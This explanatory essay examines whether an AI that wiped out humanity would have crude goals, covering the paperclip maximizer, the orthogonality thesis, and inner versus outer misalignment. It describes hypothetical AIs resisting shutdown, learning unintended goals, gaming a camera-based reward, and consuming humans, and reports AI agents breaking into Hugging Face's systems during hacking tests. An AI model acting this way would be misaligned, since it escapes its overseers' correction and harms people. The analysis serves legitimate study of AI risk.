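# Would an AI that wiped out humanity have simple goals?

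## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone on Earth. The best-known illustration of the danger is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026) gives the usual version of the story. The AI turns raw materials into paperclips and resists being shut down, because a shutdown would mean fewer paperclips. In the end it uses the atoms in human bodies too, though it has no hostility toward people.

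People often reply that the story is silly. To defeat humanity, a machine would need science, strategy and a close understanding of how people think, and it seems odd that a machine with those abilities would want to fill the universe with paperclips. The reference page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place, concedes that the machine's conduct can look "more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence".

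That reply contains two claims, and people often slip from one to the other mid-argument. The first, about motives, is that the machine would be too clever to want such a thing, because a mind outgrows trivial aims as it becomes more able. The second is that the machine would be too clever to misunderstand what people asked of it. A factory owner who asks for plenty of paperclips does not mean "at the cost of every human life", and any system able to outwit the world's armies would surely know that.

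How well a machine understands requests is separate from what it wants. An embezzler may understand the employer's wishes better than anyone else in the office, and a machine with rich and refined aims might still misread a badly worded request. So showing that AI systems interpret requests sensibly supports the claim about misunderstanding but doesn't address the claim about wanting.

### Goals, means and intelligence

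Much of the confusion comes from the word "goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps to achieve a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of tax returns in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). People have no drive to fill them out, but they do it because filing averts trouble that would interfere with things they do care about.

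The paperclip maximizer has one final goal and an enormous number of instrumental ones. It would need mines, power stations, better physics and, at least for a while, a good grasp of human politics. Someone watching it work would see very subtle planning and might never guess what the plans were for. Elaborate behavior is poor evidence of whether an agent's final goal is simple or complex, because agents with very different final goals might seek many of the same means, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

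How crude is the goal, exactly? Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has warned of this kind of catastrophe since the early 2000s, has put it in the language of decision theory, where a utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. According to Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, the machine's score rises in direct proportion to the number of paperclips and to the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. With n paperclips that last t₁, t₂, … tₙ seconds, the score is, up to a choice of scale:

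U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

The machine takes whichever action it expects to give the highest score. Given a choice between a certain 90 million paperclips and a coin toss between 200 million and none, it takes the coin toss, which yields 100 million on average (assuming all the paperclips last equally long). Every extra paperclip-second adds as much to the score as the one before, so more paperclips are always better. Yudkowsky notes that the machine doesn't have to calculate perfectly, as long as it always prefers, of any two actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

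This is a very demanding account of what it means to have a goal, and real systems may not fit it. The research group AI Impacts treats utility maximization as just one kind of goal-directedness in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a survey of weak points in the argument for catastrophe. The group doubts that commercial pressure and training must produce the kind that brings a zealous drive to control the universe. Even a utility maximizer might lack that drive if it were easy to satisfy or cared only about the near future.

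Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and the following chapters do the same except where a source uses the word differently. On this definition, intelligence does not include the choice of ends. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal.

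Bostrom chose the narrower meaning of "intelligence" because he wanted to predict what machines that are very good at achieving their goals would do. Someone might object that this rigs the debate, because in ordinary speech a being that gives up everything for paperclips is a fool, however well it plans. That is a fair point about the English word, but a machine that lacks wisdom, in whatever full sense a philosopher prefers, could still be very good at achieving its goals and therefore dangerous.

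Another question is what it means for a program to have a goal at all. People say that their car didn't want to start without believing that the car has desires. In *Danger of suggestive terminology*, TurnTrout revives an old complaint that programmers fool themselves when they label software with words such as "goal" or "understand", because these words suggest a richness that the code may lack.

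There are two accounts of what it means for an AI to have a goal. The first, Bostrom's, concerns the system's internal workings. He says that for an agent to have a set of motivations, those motivations may need to be built into the processes by which it makes decisions. The second concerns only results. In *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, Todd says that a chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves make a win more likely, and that an AI trained to make money has a goal in the same sense.

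Todd's test is much easier to apply, and it is enough for many questions about danger, since a machine that reliably makes human extinction more likely is a problem whatever is going on inside it. But it is hard to tell from this sort of evidence whether a final goal is crude or elaborate. A system that makes money might have money as its final goal, or something that money buys, and both versions would pass the same test while they were still saving.

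### How a present-day model gets its dispositions

A modern language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, acquires its habits through training, not from a final goal that someone types in. The model is a network with a huge number of adjustable numerical settings, called parameters. In pretraining, developers have it predict each next fragment of a very large body of text and adjust the parameters to reduce its errors. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with the manner of thousands of kinds of people who want different things. The developers then show it examples of good answers. They also set it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more common. For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, companies set goals, and, as Todd describes it, when the system appears to take useful steps towards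 them, they adjust its parameters to get more behavior like that. Once the model is in use, a developer or user supplies text called a prompt. An ordinary prompt steers the dispositions that training has produced without changing the parameters.

Developers can score only the behavior they observe, not the reasons behind it, so they reinforce behavior that appears right to a human judge or an automatic check.

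This differs from the machine that philosophers had in mind when the paperclip example was new. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, discussed a superintelligence with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", and recommended building it that way because it could then be relied on to keep a friendly goal once it had one. Developers of language models have not followed this advice. Engineers cannot find a top goal by looking up a line in these models, and it is an open question whether the models have a single top goal.

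### Where the paperclips came from

The paperclip example dates from 2003, though its origin is a little disputed. In the edit history of Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*, editors first traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003, and later to a message Yudkowsky had sent to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. In a message to that list in March 2003, Yudkowsky imagined a hostile AI that devoted pure computational intelligence to making an infinite number of paperclips. He added that its aim seems stupid to us only because we bring our whole moral outlook to the question. One of the earliest versions of the example therefore already included a reply to the claim that a clever machine would not pursue such a goal.

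Bostrom's paper of the same year mentions paperclips twice. He first argues that artificial minds need not share human motives, and gives paperclips as a "completely arbitrary" goal that a superintelligence might have and would defend against change. He returns to the example in a list of ways that creating a superintelligence could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the resulting machine could turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

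In Bostrom's paper, no one asks the AI for paperclips. He does not describe the programmers' mistake, and nothing in his wording requires that they wanted paperclips. Yet the example is now usually told as a story in which people order the AI to make them. In TDWI's account, for example, people have "given" the AI its single goal.

Miessler's *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer* applies that reading to an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the standard paperclip scenario, as Miessler describes it, someone says "I want as many paperclips as possible", and the twist is that the AI does what it was asked. If the AI had come up with a goal of its own, he writes, "that would be a separate problem".

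According to the historical note on LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the separate problem, in which people give a machine some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. The paperclips stood for whatever goal training happened to produce. They were a convenient example because nobody was likely to build such a machine on purpose and because paperclips carry little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The page now uses the term "squiggle maximizer" for a machine that fills the universe with tiny molecular shapes, which people would be unlikely to request.

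Yudkowsky's clarification came much later, and his 2003 sentences about paperclips neither confirm nor refute his account of what he intended, because he doesn't explain in them how the machine got its goal. Bostrom's phrase about a mistake in design is closer to the popular reading, and he ends the passage with a warning to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it". Readers who took the example as a fable about wishes therefore had some basis for doing so. But what each writer meant matters little to the question of what might kill people, since the two readings describe different failures and either could happen, whichever one the example was first about.

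### Outer and inner misalignment

Researchers distinguish between outer and inner misalignment. Outer misalignment occurs when people specify a rule, reward or request that fails to capture what they want, and the system pursues it as written. The factory that orders too many paperclips is an example. Inner misalignment occurs when training produces a goal other than the specified one, which may itself be good. This would happen if a laboratory tried to train a helpful assistant and ended up with a system that pursues molecular squiggles.

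Training can reward one goal and produce another. Suppose developers train a robot to find its way out of mazes, and every exit in the training mazes happens to be green. A robot whose goal is to leave the maze and a robot whose goal is to reach green things will earn identical scores, so the training doesn't favor the first over the second. The developers would find out which one they have when they put it in a maze with a red exit and a green wall.

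Wikipedia's article *Inner alignment* illustrates the same gap with human evolution. Natural selection favored reproductive success, but it produced humans who pursue pleasure, sometimes at the expense of reproduction. Biologists know that natural selection favored reproduction, but this knowledge does not make them want more children, and many of them use contraception.

This analogy has limits, because natural selection had no engineers who could inspect the results and correct them. It is still a clear case of understanding a process without adopting its target. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devote a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to the problem, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". The online *Resources for Chapter 4* includes the question of whether training would tune out a wrong preference, since the preference ought to be a disadvantage. The maze suggests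 part of an answer. Training removes a wrong goal to the extent that the goal lowers scores during training, and some wrong goals may not lower them.

One version of the objection, that a clever machine would not misunderstand its orders, is a strong reply to the factory story. Bostrom himself suggested in 2003 that people could enlist a superintelligence to work out "the real intention of our request", and so reduce the risk from clumsy wording. He still thought people had to be careful about the machine's top-level goal, and he was right, because a machine that can work out what people mean will act on it only if it already has some motive to do so.

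The claim that an intelligent AI would understand what people meant doesn't address inner misalignment, because that problem doesn't come from misread instructions. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* goes further and argues that people don't know how to ask even for ten paperclips without causing a massacre, however precisely they word the request. This is a much stronger claim than the maze example or the analogy with evolution can support, and it needs evidence about what training actually produces.

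The claim that a clever machine would not want paperclips goes further. If it is true, it rules out both stories, because a very capable mind could not keep such a goal, however it came by it.

The dispute raises four questions. Can a very intelligent machine have a crude final goal? If so, is it likely to, given how greater intelligence affects goals and how training affects models? Does the crudeness matter to human survival, or would a machine with a grand and intricate purpose need the same land, energy and atoms? And can better instructions prevent the disaster? A person could think crude goals very unlikely and still expect human extinction, because they think elaborate goals would be just as deadly.

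## What makes a goal simple or complex

Word count is a poor measure of how complex a goal is. "Make paperclips" is two words long, which may be part of why it sounds crude, but "promote human happiness" is only one word longer and few people would call it crude. Judging whether intelligence makes goals more complex requires a better measure, and the usual candidate comes from computer science.

### Description length

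The description length of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Its other name is Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, give the definition for strings of ones and zeros. Let U be a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer if it has the right program. (A general-purpose programming language will do just as well.) For a string x,

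K_U(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x

where p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U(p) is what the machine has printed when the program stops.

The first million digits of pi and the results of a million rolls of a ten-sided die both look patternless. But a few lines of code can print the digits of pi, while almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of rolls can print the rolls. The digits of pi are therefore simple and the die rolls complex, if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints them.

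Description length can be defined for goals as well as for strings of digits. If a goal is a utility function, its description length is the length of the shortest program that takes in an outcome and returns the score. That length depends heavily on how the outcome is represented. If the program receives an inventory of objects, it can count the paperclips with one instruction. If it receives the position of every atom, it also needs instructions for identifying which atoms make up a paperclip.

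No program can compute K for every string. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that people can find better and better upper limits by searching through programs and keeping the shortest one found so far that produces the string. Lower limits are much harder to establish, because nobody can prove that a particular string's K exceeds a certain threshold, which depends on the axioms one accepts. A short program is therefore enough to show that a goal is simple, but the only evidence that a goal is complex may be that nobody has managed to find such a program.

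### How much the choice of language matters

Description length depends on the machine, but only up to a point. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets U run programs meant for V. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) can exceed K_V(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, with an interpreter that lets V run U's programs. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, and it is the same for every x.

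The choice of machine matters little for very long strings, because c stays fixed while the strings grow, but it can determine which of two short strings counts as simpler. Suppose c is 500 bits, and one goal takes 200 bits on U while another takes 900. On V the first goal could take as many as 700 bits and the second as few as 400, which would reverse their order. The theorem rules out a reversal only when the gap is larger than 2c, which here is 1,000 bits, or about two lines of ordinary text.

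The constant can also be far larger than 500. Delahaye and Zenil point out that it has no upper limit, and that for any two strings of unequal complexity, someone could construct a universal machine that reverses their order. This is done by building a long program into the machine and giving it a very short name. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that any sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. A programming language could have a one-character command for "maximize human happiness, properly understood", and in that language hardly any goal would be simpler.

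This looks like cheating, but it is hard to say what rule it breaks. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses "gruesome" machines, on which a run of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a run of only zeros. Someone who uses such a machine to measure simplicity, and who predicts by preferring simple patterns, may see a row of zeros and expect a one. Defenders of the method reply that people who start with different machines will come to agree as more data arrives. That reply is reasonable for prediction, but it doesn't help much with goals, because more data won't reveal whether paperclips or staples are the simpler thing to want.

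A more useful reply is that sensible languages give similar estimates of complexity. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected estimates from reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* has a more or less definite value. Delahaye and Zenil tested for this kind of agreement by running all 4,096 Turing machines (idealized computers) of one very small type and 256 cellular automata (rows of cells that update by a fixed rule). They ranked short strings of zeros and ones by how often each system produced them, on the theory that strings with short programs should appear more often. For three-digit strings the two rankings were close, and they matched once the researchers grouped each string with its mirror image and with the string that swaps its zeros and ones. This is mildly encouraging,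 though three-digit strings are very different from goals.

If Kolmogorov was right, we can safely compare two goals whose lengths differ by many thousands of bits, but a difference of a few hundred bits means little. However, his estimate was about programming languages, which people don't use to state their goals and minds don't use to represent the world.

### A paperclip and a hydrogen atom

The goal of making as many paperclips as possible is slightly simpler in English than the goal of making as many hydrogen atoms as possible, because "paperclip" has nine letters and "hydrogen atom" has twelve.

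In particle physics, a hydrogen atom is one proton and one electron in a bound state, plus one or two neutrons in the rarer isotopes. A program given a list of particles could count hydrogen atoms with a short rule. A one-gram steel paperclip contains roughly 10²² atoms. Any ordinary paperclip will do, so the program doesn't need the position of each atom, but it does need a rule that separates the arrangements of atoms that are paperclips from those that are not. The rule must cover shape, size and stiffness. If a paperclip has to be able to hold paper, the rule must define paper as well. Described in terms of particles, the paperclip is much more complex than the hydrogen atom, and reversing their order this way doesn't require a specially contrived machine.

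English is brief here because the listener has handled paperclips before. An interpreter that translated English into physics would have to contain everything an English speaker knows about paperclips, and about happiness too, so the constant between these two languages is enormous. The cost splits into two parts:

K(goal) ≤ K(concepts) + K(goal, given the concepts) + a constant

The first term on the right is the complexity of the agent's concepts, and the second is the complexity of stating the goal once the agent has those concepts. An agent that already needs the concept of a paperclip to read English or run an office can have paperclips as its goal with very little added complexity.

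In the following chapters, a final goal is simple if it has a short description in terms of the agent's ontology, the set of concepts the agent uses to represent the world. The same goal can therefore be simple for one agent and complex for another, and its complexity may change if the agent's concepts change. By this definition, almost any goal with a name, including human happiness, is simple for an agent that thinks in something like English. It is a separate and difficult question whether the agent's concept of happiness is the same as ours.

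### Other things people mean by "simple"

People also call a goal simple because the agent has only one, because it asks for a limited amount, because the plan for reaching it is easy, or because the result would be monotonous. None of these is the same as having a short description.

Imagine a machine that wants sixteen kinds of object, from paperclips to teapots. This sounds richer than wanting paperclips alone. Let n₁ be the number of objects of the first kind and w₁ the value the machine places on each, and so on for the rest. Its score could be

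U = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₁₆n₁₆

This sum is a single utility function, so whether the machine has one final goal or sixteen depends only on how we count. Its description might be sixteen times as long as the one for paperclips, or hardly longer at all if the sixteen kinds are paperclips of different sizes. The machine probably wouldn't make all sixteen kinds. If they compete for the same raw materials, it gets the highest score by making only the kind that yields the most value per atom, so it might fill the universe with teapots. To get a mixture, its designers could use a rule no longer than the sum that makes the score equal to the smallest of the sixteen counts, which rises only when the machine makes more of whatever is scarcest.

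Limiting a goal doesn't make it shorter to describe. If a machine's goal is to have ten paperclips and no more, its score is min(n, 10), where n is the number of paperclips, and this takes a few more bits to write than n does. The limit could greatly change how the machine behaves while barely changing the length of the goal's description.

A plan's complexity also varies independently of its goal's complexity. The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody has found a page-long plan for beating a champion. A grandmother with complicated hopes for each of her grandchildren can pursue all those hopes at once by saving money every month.

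As for monotony, consider the goal of making as many different kinds of object as possible. It is short, and the result would be extremely varied. There is admittedly a technical sense in which a simple goal leads to a simple outcome. Given a finite list of possible outcomes, a program can score each one and return the best, so

K(best outcome) ≤ K(list of outcomes) + K(goal) + a constant

The digits of pi also have a short description, but they never settle into a repeating pattern. So people who fear a dull universe are worried about something other than description length.

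Bostrom gives three examples of goals a machine might have: counting the grains of sand on Boracay (an island in the Philippines), calculating digits of pi forever, and maximizing the number of paperclips. The table lists them alongside three others.

| Goal | Length of description | Final goals | Scope | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the sand on Boracay | Short in English, long in physics | One | Limited | Tedious but easy to state | One number |
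| Compute digits of pi | Short in mathematics | One | Unlimited | Easy at first, then ever more computers | Uniform machinery, varied digits |
| Make paperclips | Short in English, long in physics | One | Unlimited | Very complex | Uniform |
| Make sixteen kinds of object | Up to sixteen times as long as for one | One or sixteen | Unlimited | Very complex | Uniform or mixed, depending on the scoring rule |
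| Do what is right | Short in English, otherwise disputed | One in form | Depends on what is right | Depends on what is right | Depends on what is right |
| Maximize human happiness | Short in English, probably very long in physics | One in form | Unlimited | Very complex | Possibly uniform |

Even the goal about pi is more complex than it looks. The program that prints the digits is short, but a machine whose goal is for the world to contain as many computed digits as possible needs a rule for which physical events count as computing one. The rule has to cover, for example, whether a digit counts if another machine has already computed it, or if nothing stores it.

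The length of a full description of the goal "do what is right" depends on moral philosophy. The description might be fairly short if the correct morality is to maximize pleasure, but it would be very long if morality consists of hundreds of separate considerations. If there are no moral facts, the phrase may not describe any definite goal.

### Which goals would be easier to build

Bostrom claims that it would be "easier to create an AI with simple goals like these" than one with human-like values and dispositions. He treats this as fairly obvious and doesn't spend long on it. If he is right, that is a reason to expect crude goals, because engineers who build a powerful machine before they know how to give it good values might still be able to give it crude ones.

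Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks that even crude goals are harder to specify than they look. Bostrom observed in his later book *Superintelligence* that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it all the way down to mathematical operations and the contents of memory. Petersen replies that the same is true of paperclips. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would need a definition that settles whether staples or C-clamps count. The definition would also have to cover paperclips that are 20 nanometers long, so flimsy that they would snap on first use, or inside a computer simulation. It would even have to settle whether an object is still a paperclip once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more paperclips. Giving the machine a sample and asking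 for more things like it doesn't help, because someone still has to specify which of the sample's features matter, and the dust on its surface presumably doesn't.

"Maximize paperclips" is badly underspecified, and a programmer would find it very hard to write out in full. This is consistent with Bostrom's claim that human values are even harder to define. A dangerous machine also doesn't need our vague, everyday concept of a paperclip. Petersen concedes that engineers might specify one exact type of paperclip, down to the alloy and the tolerances, and that if this goal were enough to get a superintelligence going, "we would still be in serious trouble". His argument shows that our ordinary concept of a paperclip is more complicated than it seems, but it doesn't rule out many other crude goals that a programmer could write down.

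All of this assumes that someone writes the goal as code. Developers train today's models instead, so the length of a written definition is no longer the obstacle. A network trained on photographs of paperclips will classify a staple one way or another even though nobody wrote a rule for it. Part of Petersen's point still holds, because the examples leave some cases open, as the green exits did in the maze, and the developers don't choose how the network fills the gaps. None of the photographs would show a 20-nanometer paperclip, which is the kind that a machine trying to make as many paperclips as possible would favor.

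Training changes Bostrom's comparison more. The easiest goals to train an AI towards are those that developers can check with little effort, such as points in a video game. Paperclips are harder, and Petersen gives the example of a machine that is rewarded when a camera detects a big pile of them, and that may learn to stare at photographs instead. Human values are harder still, because no instrument measures them and human judges disagree. This supports Bostrom's ranking, but mostly for reasons other than description length.

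Human values take longer to describe than paperclips, which would be a huge handicap in hand-written code but may be a small one in a trained model. A language model learns the concepts of kindness and fairness from its training text, just as it learns the concept of a paperclip. If it already has all of these concepts, singling out human-like values might take only slightly more information than singling out paperclips. Knowing what kindness is doesn't make a model kind, however. Bostrom's claim is convincing for machines with hand-written goals, but for trained ones it is a guess that only evidence about training could confirm.

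### Whether human values have a short description

Yudkowsky has argued for many years that human values are complex in Kolmogorov's sense, meaning that no short rule captures what people care about. *Complexity of value*, a page on Arbital, an AI safety reference site to which he contributed, sets out the claim. An AI that had to do the right thing without observing humans any further after it was built would need preferences containing a large amount of data. Yudkowsky's claim that good values take much longer to describe than a goal like making diamonds goes beyond the orthogonality thesis. Paperclip maximizers could be possible even if good values took only slightly longer to describe, and then building a benevolent machine might not be especially hard.

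The page begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Someone might try to shorten the list by arguing that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. Arbital's test for such arguments is a good one: ask what a very powerful agent would do if it cared only about happiness. A weak agent might give people a little more freedom to make them happier, but a powerful one would find something more efficient, such as making a vast number of brains fixed at maximum happiness. Most people recoil from that, which suggests that they don't value freedom only as a means to happiness.

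A definition of happiness keeps getting longer as one tries to make it precise. In the page's example, a programmer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and the AI proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and when corrected again, a human in a simulated world. The programmer then has to explain that relationships should be real, and after that, what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmer's answers adds information that the AI could not have derived from the earlier ones.

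Yudkowsky also gives an evolutionary reason. Natural selection gave people many separate drives, each of which happened to help their ancestors, and there is no particular reason why drives acquired by accident should reduce to a simple formula. Knowledge is different, according to Arbital. Good reasoning about facts may have a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. That would explain why a species that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could discover general relativity. If values have no such core, a machine that behaves well on familiar moral problems may still go wrong on an unfamiliar one.

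The page's most mathematical argument is weaker, because it applies to strings chosen at random, and human values were not chosen at random. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 bytes and only about 256⁹⁹⁰ programs of 990 bytes or fewer, so at most about one string in 10²⁴ can be shortened by even ten bytes. By this reasoning, anyone who tries to reduce human values to one simple principle, as Jeremy Bentham did with pleasure, would seem very unlikely to succeed. A short description of the planets' motions would have seemed just as unlikely, but Newton described them in a few lines.

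A critic can also question what belongs in the description. People get bored, for instance, but they might not insist on keeping boredom if they thought about it for long enough. Much of the complexity in human behavior may be habit that people would gladly drop, and some people conclude on reflection that only pleasure and suffering matter. Including only those two would make the description much shorter, though perhaps not as short as it seems. A utilitarian still has to state which physical systems feel pleasure, whether a program feels ten times as much when it stores a number ten times as large, and whether to maximize the total or the average.

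The more interesting reply is that a simple learning process may have generated all this complexity. On this view people start with a few basic drives and learn the rest from experience. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the result is simple:

K(values) ≤ K(learning process) + K(experience) + a constant

A short learning process can produce values with a very long description, because the experience it learns from may contain a great deal of information. The values are sure to have a short description only if a short program also generates that experience. Arbital allows that such a program might exist, and imagines a small machine that re-runs evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. Kolmogorov complexity counts only a program's length, so the enormous running time and the discarded species would not increase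 it. The page therefore restricts its claim to methods that are feasible and morally acceptable.

The reply works better as practical advice. If people learned their values, engineers might not have to write those values down, and could instead build a machine that learns them from people. Arbital describes something like this as necessary but probably not easy. If a full specification took 1,000 bytes, the examples the machine learns from might leave 50 of them ambiguous. How much that matters depends on whether value is fragile, meaning that small errors in the specification would ruin the result. So a person can believe that human values came from a simple process, and even that they have a short description in the strict mathematical sense, and still agree with Yudkowsky that no programmer could write them into a machine by hand.

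## Whether a very intelligent system can have a crude goal

Bostrom thinks we can learn little about machines from the fact that nobody has met a brilliant person who wanted only paperclips, because all human minds are so alike. He compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains had nearly the same structure, and they would be close neighbors on a map of all possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, since it too would have evolved, but a machine need not care about any of these things.

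That removes one reason for doubting that crude goals are possible. Bostrom also argues directly that they are possible, based on how planning works. An agent that plans well predicts the results of its available actions and picks the one whose results best fit its goal. The skill is in predicting and searching, which work the same way for any goal. A program that can find the fastest road to a hospital can also find the fastest road to a casino. Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a position on one does not fix the position on the other.

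The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A person who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, learning alone cannot give a machine a new final goal. This would answer the objection that intelligence brings certain beliefs and that these beliefs bring motives with them.

Philosophers still argue about Hume's view, so Bostrom explains how the thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, a machine's existing desire for paperclips might be stronger than the motive such a belief creates. A machine might also become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, though it still steers toward a particular result. Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these cases is, but the thesis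 is only about what is possible, so it holds if any one of them is possible.

He also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the pain will hurt and that he will feel it. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute this, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning.

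### A ceiling without a floor

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motives. Connecting a goal to a system's decision-making may also take processing power, and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The memory limit sets a ceiling on the complexity of a goal. If a mind has room for a goal of at most M bits, it can hold any goal for which

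K(goal) ≤ M

Raising M allows more complex goals without excluding simple ones, since a goal that fits in a thousand bits also fits in a billion. An argument that a very intelligent machine must have a complex goal would need a minimum complexity that rises with intelligence, and the memory limit doesn't provide one. Neither does the exception about wanting to be stupid, which excludes a goal because it conflicts with staying intelligent. The goal of making paperclips has no such conflict, because a more intelligent machine can make more of them.

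*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012 and dropped the word when he reused the passage in *Superintelligence*. The essay argues that they are strong. It says there are countless goals that any given mind can't comprehend, and countless others that would undermine themselves in practice, so the exceptions defeat the thesis as Bostrom states it. The exceptions would refute a claim that every goal can go with every level of intelligence, but Bostrom wrote "more or less any". Making paperclips is neither too hard for a superintelligence to comprehend nor self-defeating. The essay also accepts that possible minds could differ in their goals far more than our experience of people and animals suggests.

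### The weak form and the strong form

The orthogonality thesis has a weak form and a much bolder strong form. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky states the weak form as the claim that some possible agent has the goal of making paperclips, because making paperclips is a tractable problem. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be complicated, inefficient or damaged in any way, and that the only difficulty in pursuing the goal is working out how to achieve it.

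Yudkowsky asks us to imagine aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips each plan would yield and looking for plans with a high yield, while still meeting needs such as eating. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to solve the same problems, and Yudkowsky concludes that it could do so at least as well as an equally intelligent being making paperclips for money.

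The thesis doesn't cover goals that nobody could achieve, however much the aliens paid. For example, nobody can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or work out how to make a scrambled code, computed from the exact quantum state of the universe, come out as zero as often as possible.

The story about the aliens shows that planning to make paperclips requires no special kind of thinking. It may not show the same about wanting nothing but paperclips, because the people in the story keep all their other motives. A critic might say that a machine with no curiosity would never study electromagnetism and would fall behind rivals that did. Yudkowsky answers that if we can see how physics would help with making paperclips, a machine at least as clever as we are can see it too, and will study physics for that reason.

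A subtler worry is that the machine might need a blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, which would make it worse at other things. Yudkowsky accepts that this, if true, would refute the strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

His best evidence against the blind spot comes from mathematics. Researchers have written formulas for ideal agents with unlimited computing power, and many of these formulas leave the utility function blank, so anyone can fill in paperclips or human happiness. A few designs allow only goals about the agent's own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Later formulas describe agents that can examine and rewrite themselves while keeping the same preferences. As of early 2017, these agents needed computing time that grew roughly as a double exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. For a statement of size 10, that could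 mean 2^(2^10) steps, a number with 309 digits.

Nobody could run such an agent. Yudkowsky argues that a critic must claim that engineers could make these designs efficient only for certain goals, such as protecting all sentient life, and never for making paperclips. There is no known reason to believe this, but no working example rules it out, so the mathematics supports the strong form without proving it.

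Description length gives another way to write the strong form:

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + a constant

On this account, turning a paperclip maximizer into a staple maximizer changes only the second term on the right. An agent's description would be longer than the formula predicts if it needed a specially built blind spot to keep wanting paperclips, and shorter if its goal reused machinery that its intelligence needed anyway, as a goal of acquiring knowledge might. Some critics doubt that minds divide into these two parts, because much of what a mind values may shift as it learns. The formula also covers only length, so it doesn't show that the goal about the universe's scrambled code, though short to write down, is hopeless to pursue.

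### Possible and likely

Both forms of the orthogonality thesis are about which agents could exist, and neither gives the probability that developers will build one of them. A very intelligent system with a crude goal could therefore be possible but unlikely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal we liked, even if we knew how to build the intelligent part.

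A comment in *Orthogonality is expensive* says that, in practice, people use the orthogonality thesis to support a story in which a fairly dumb AI acquires a silly goal, such as building squiggles, and keeps it after becoming vastly more intelligent. Defending that story requires evidence that training tends to produce silly goals and that such goals tend to survive a great increase in intelligence. The mere possibility of a highly intelligent squiggle maximizer is not evidence for either claim.

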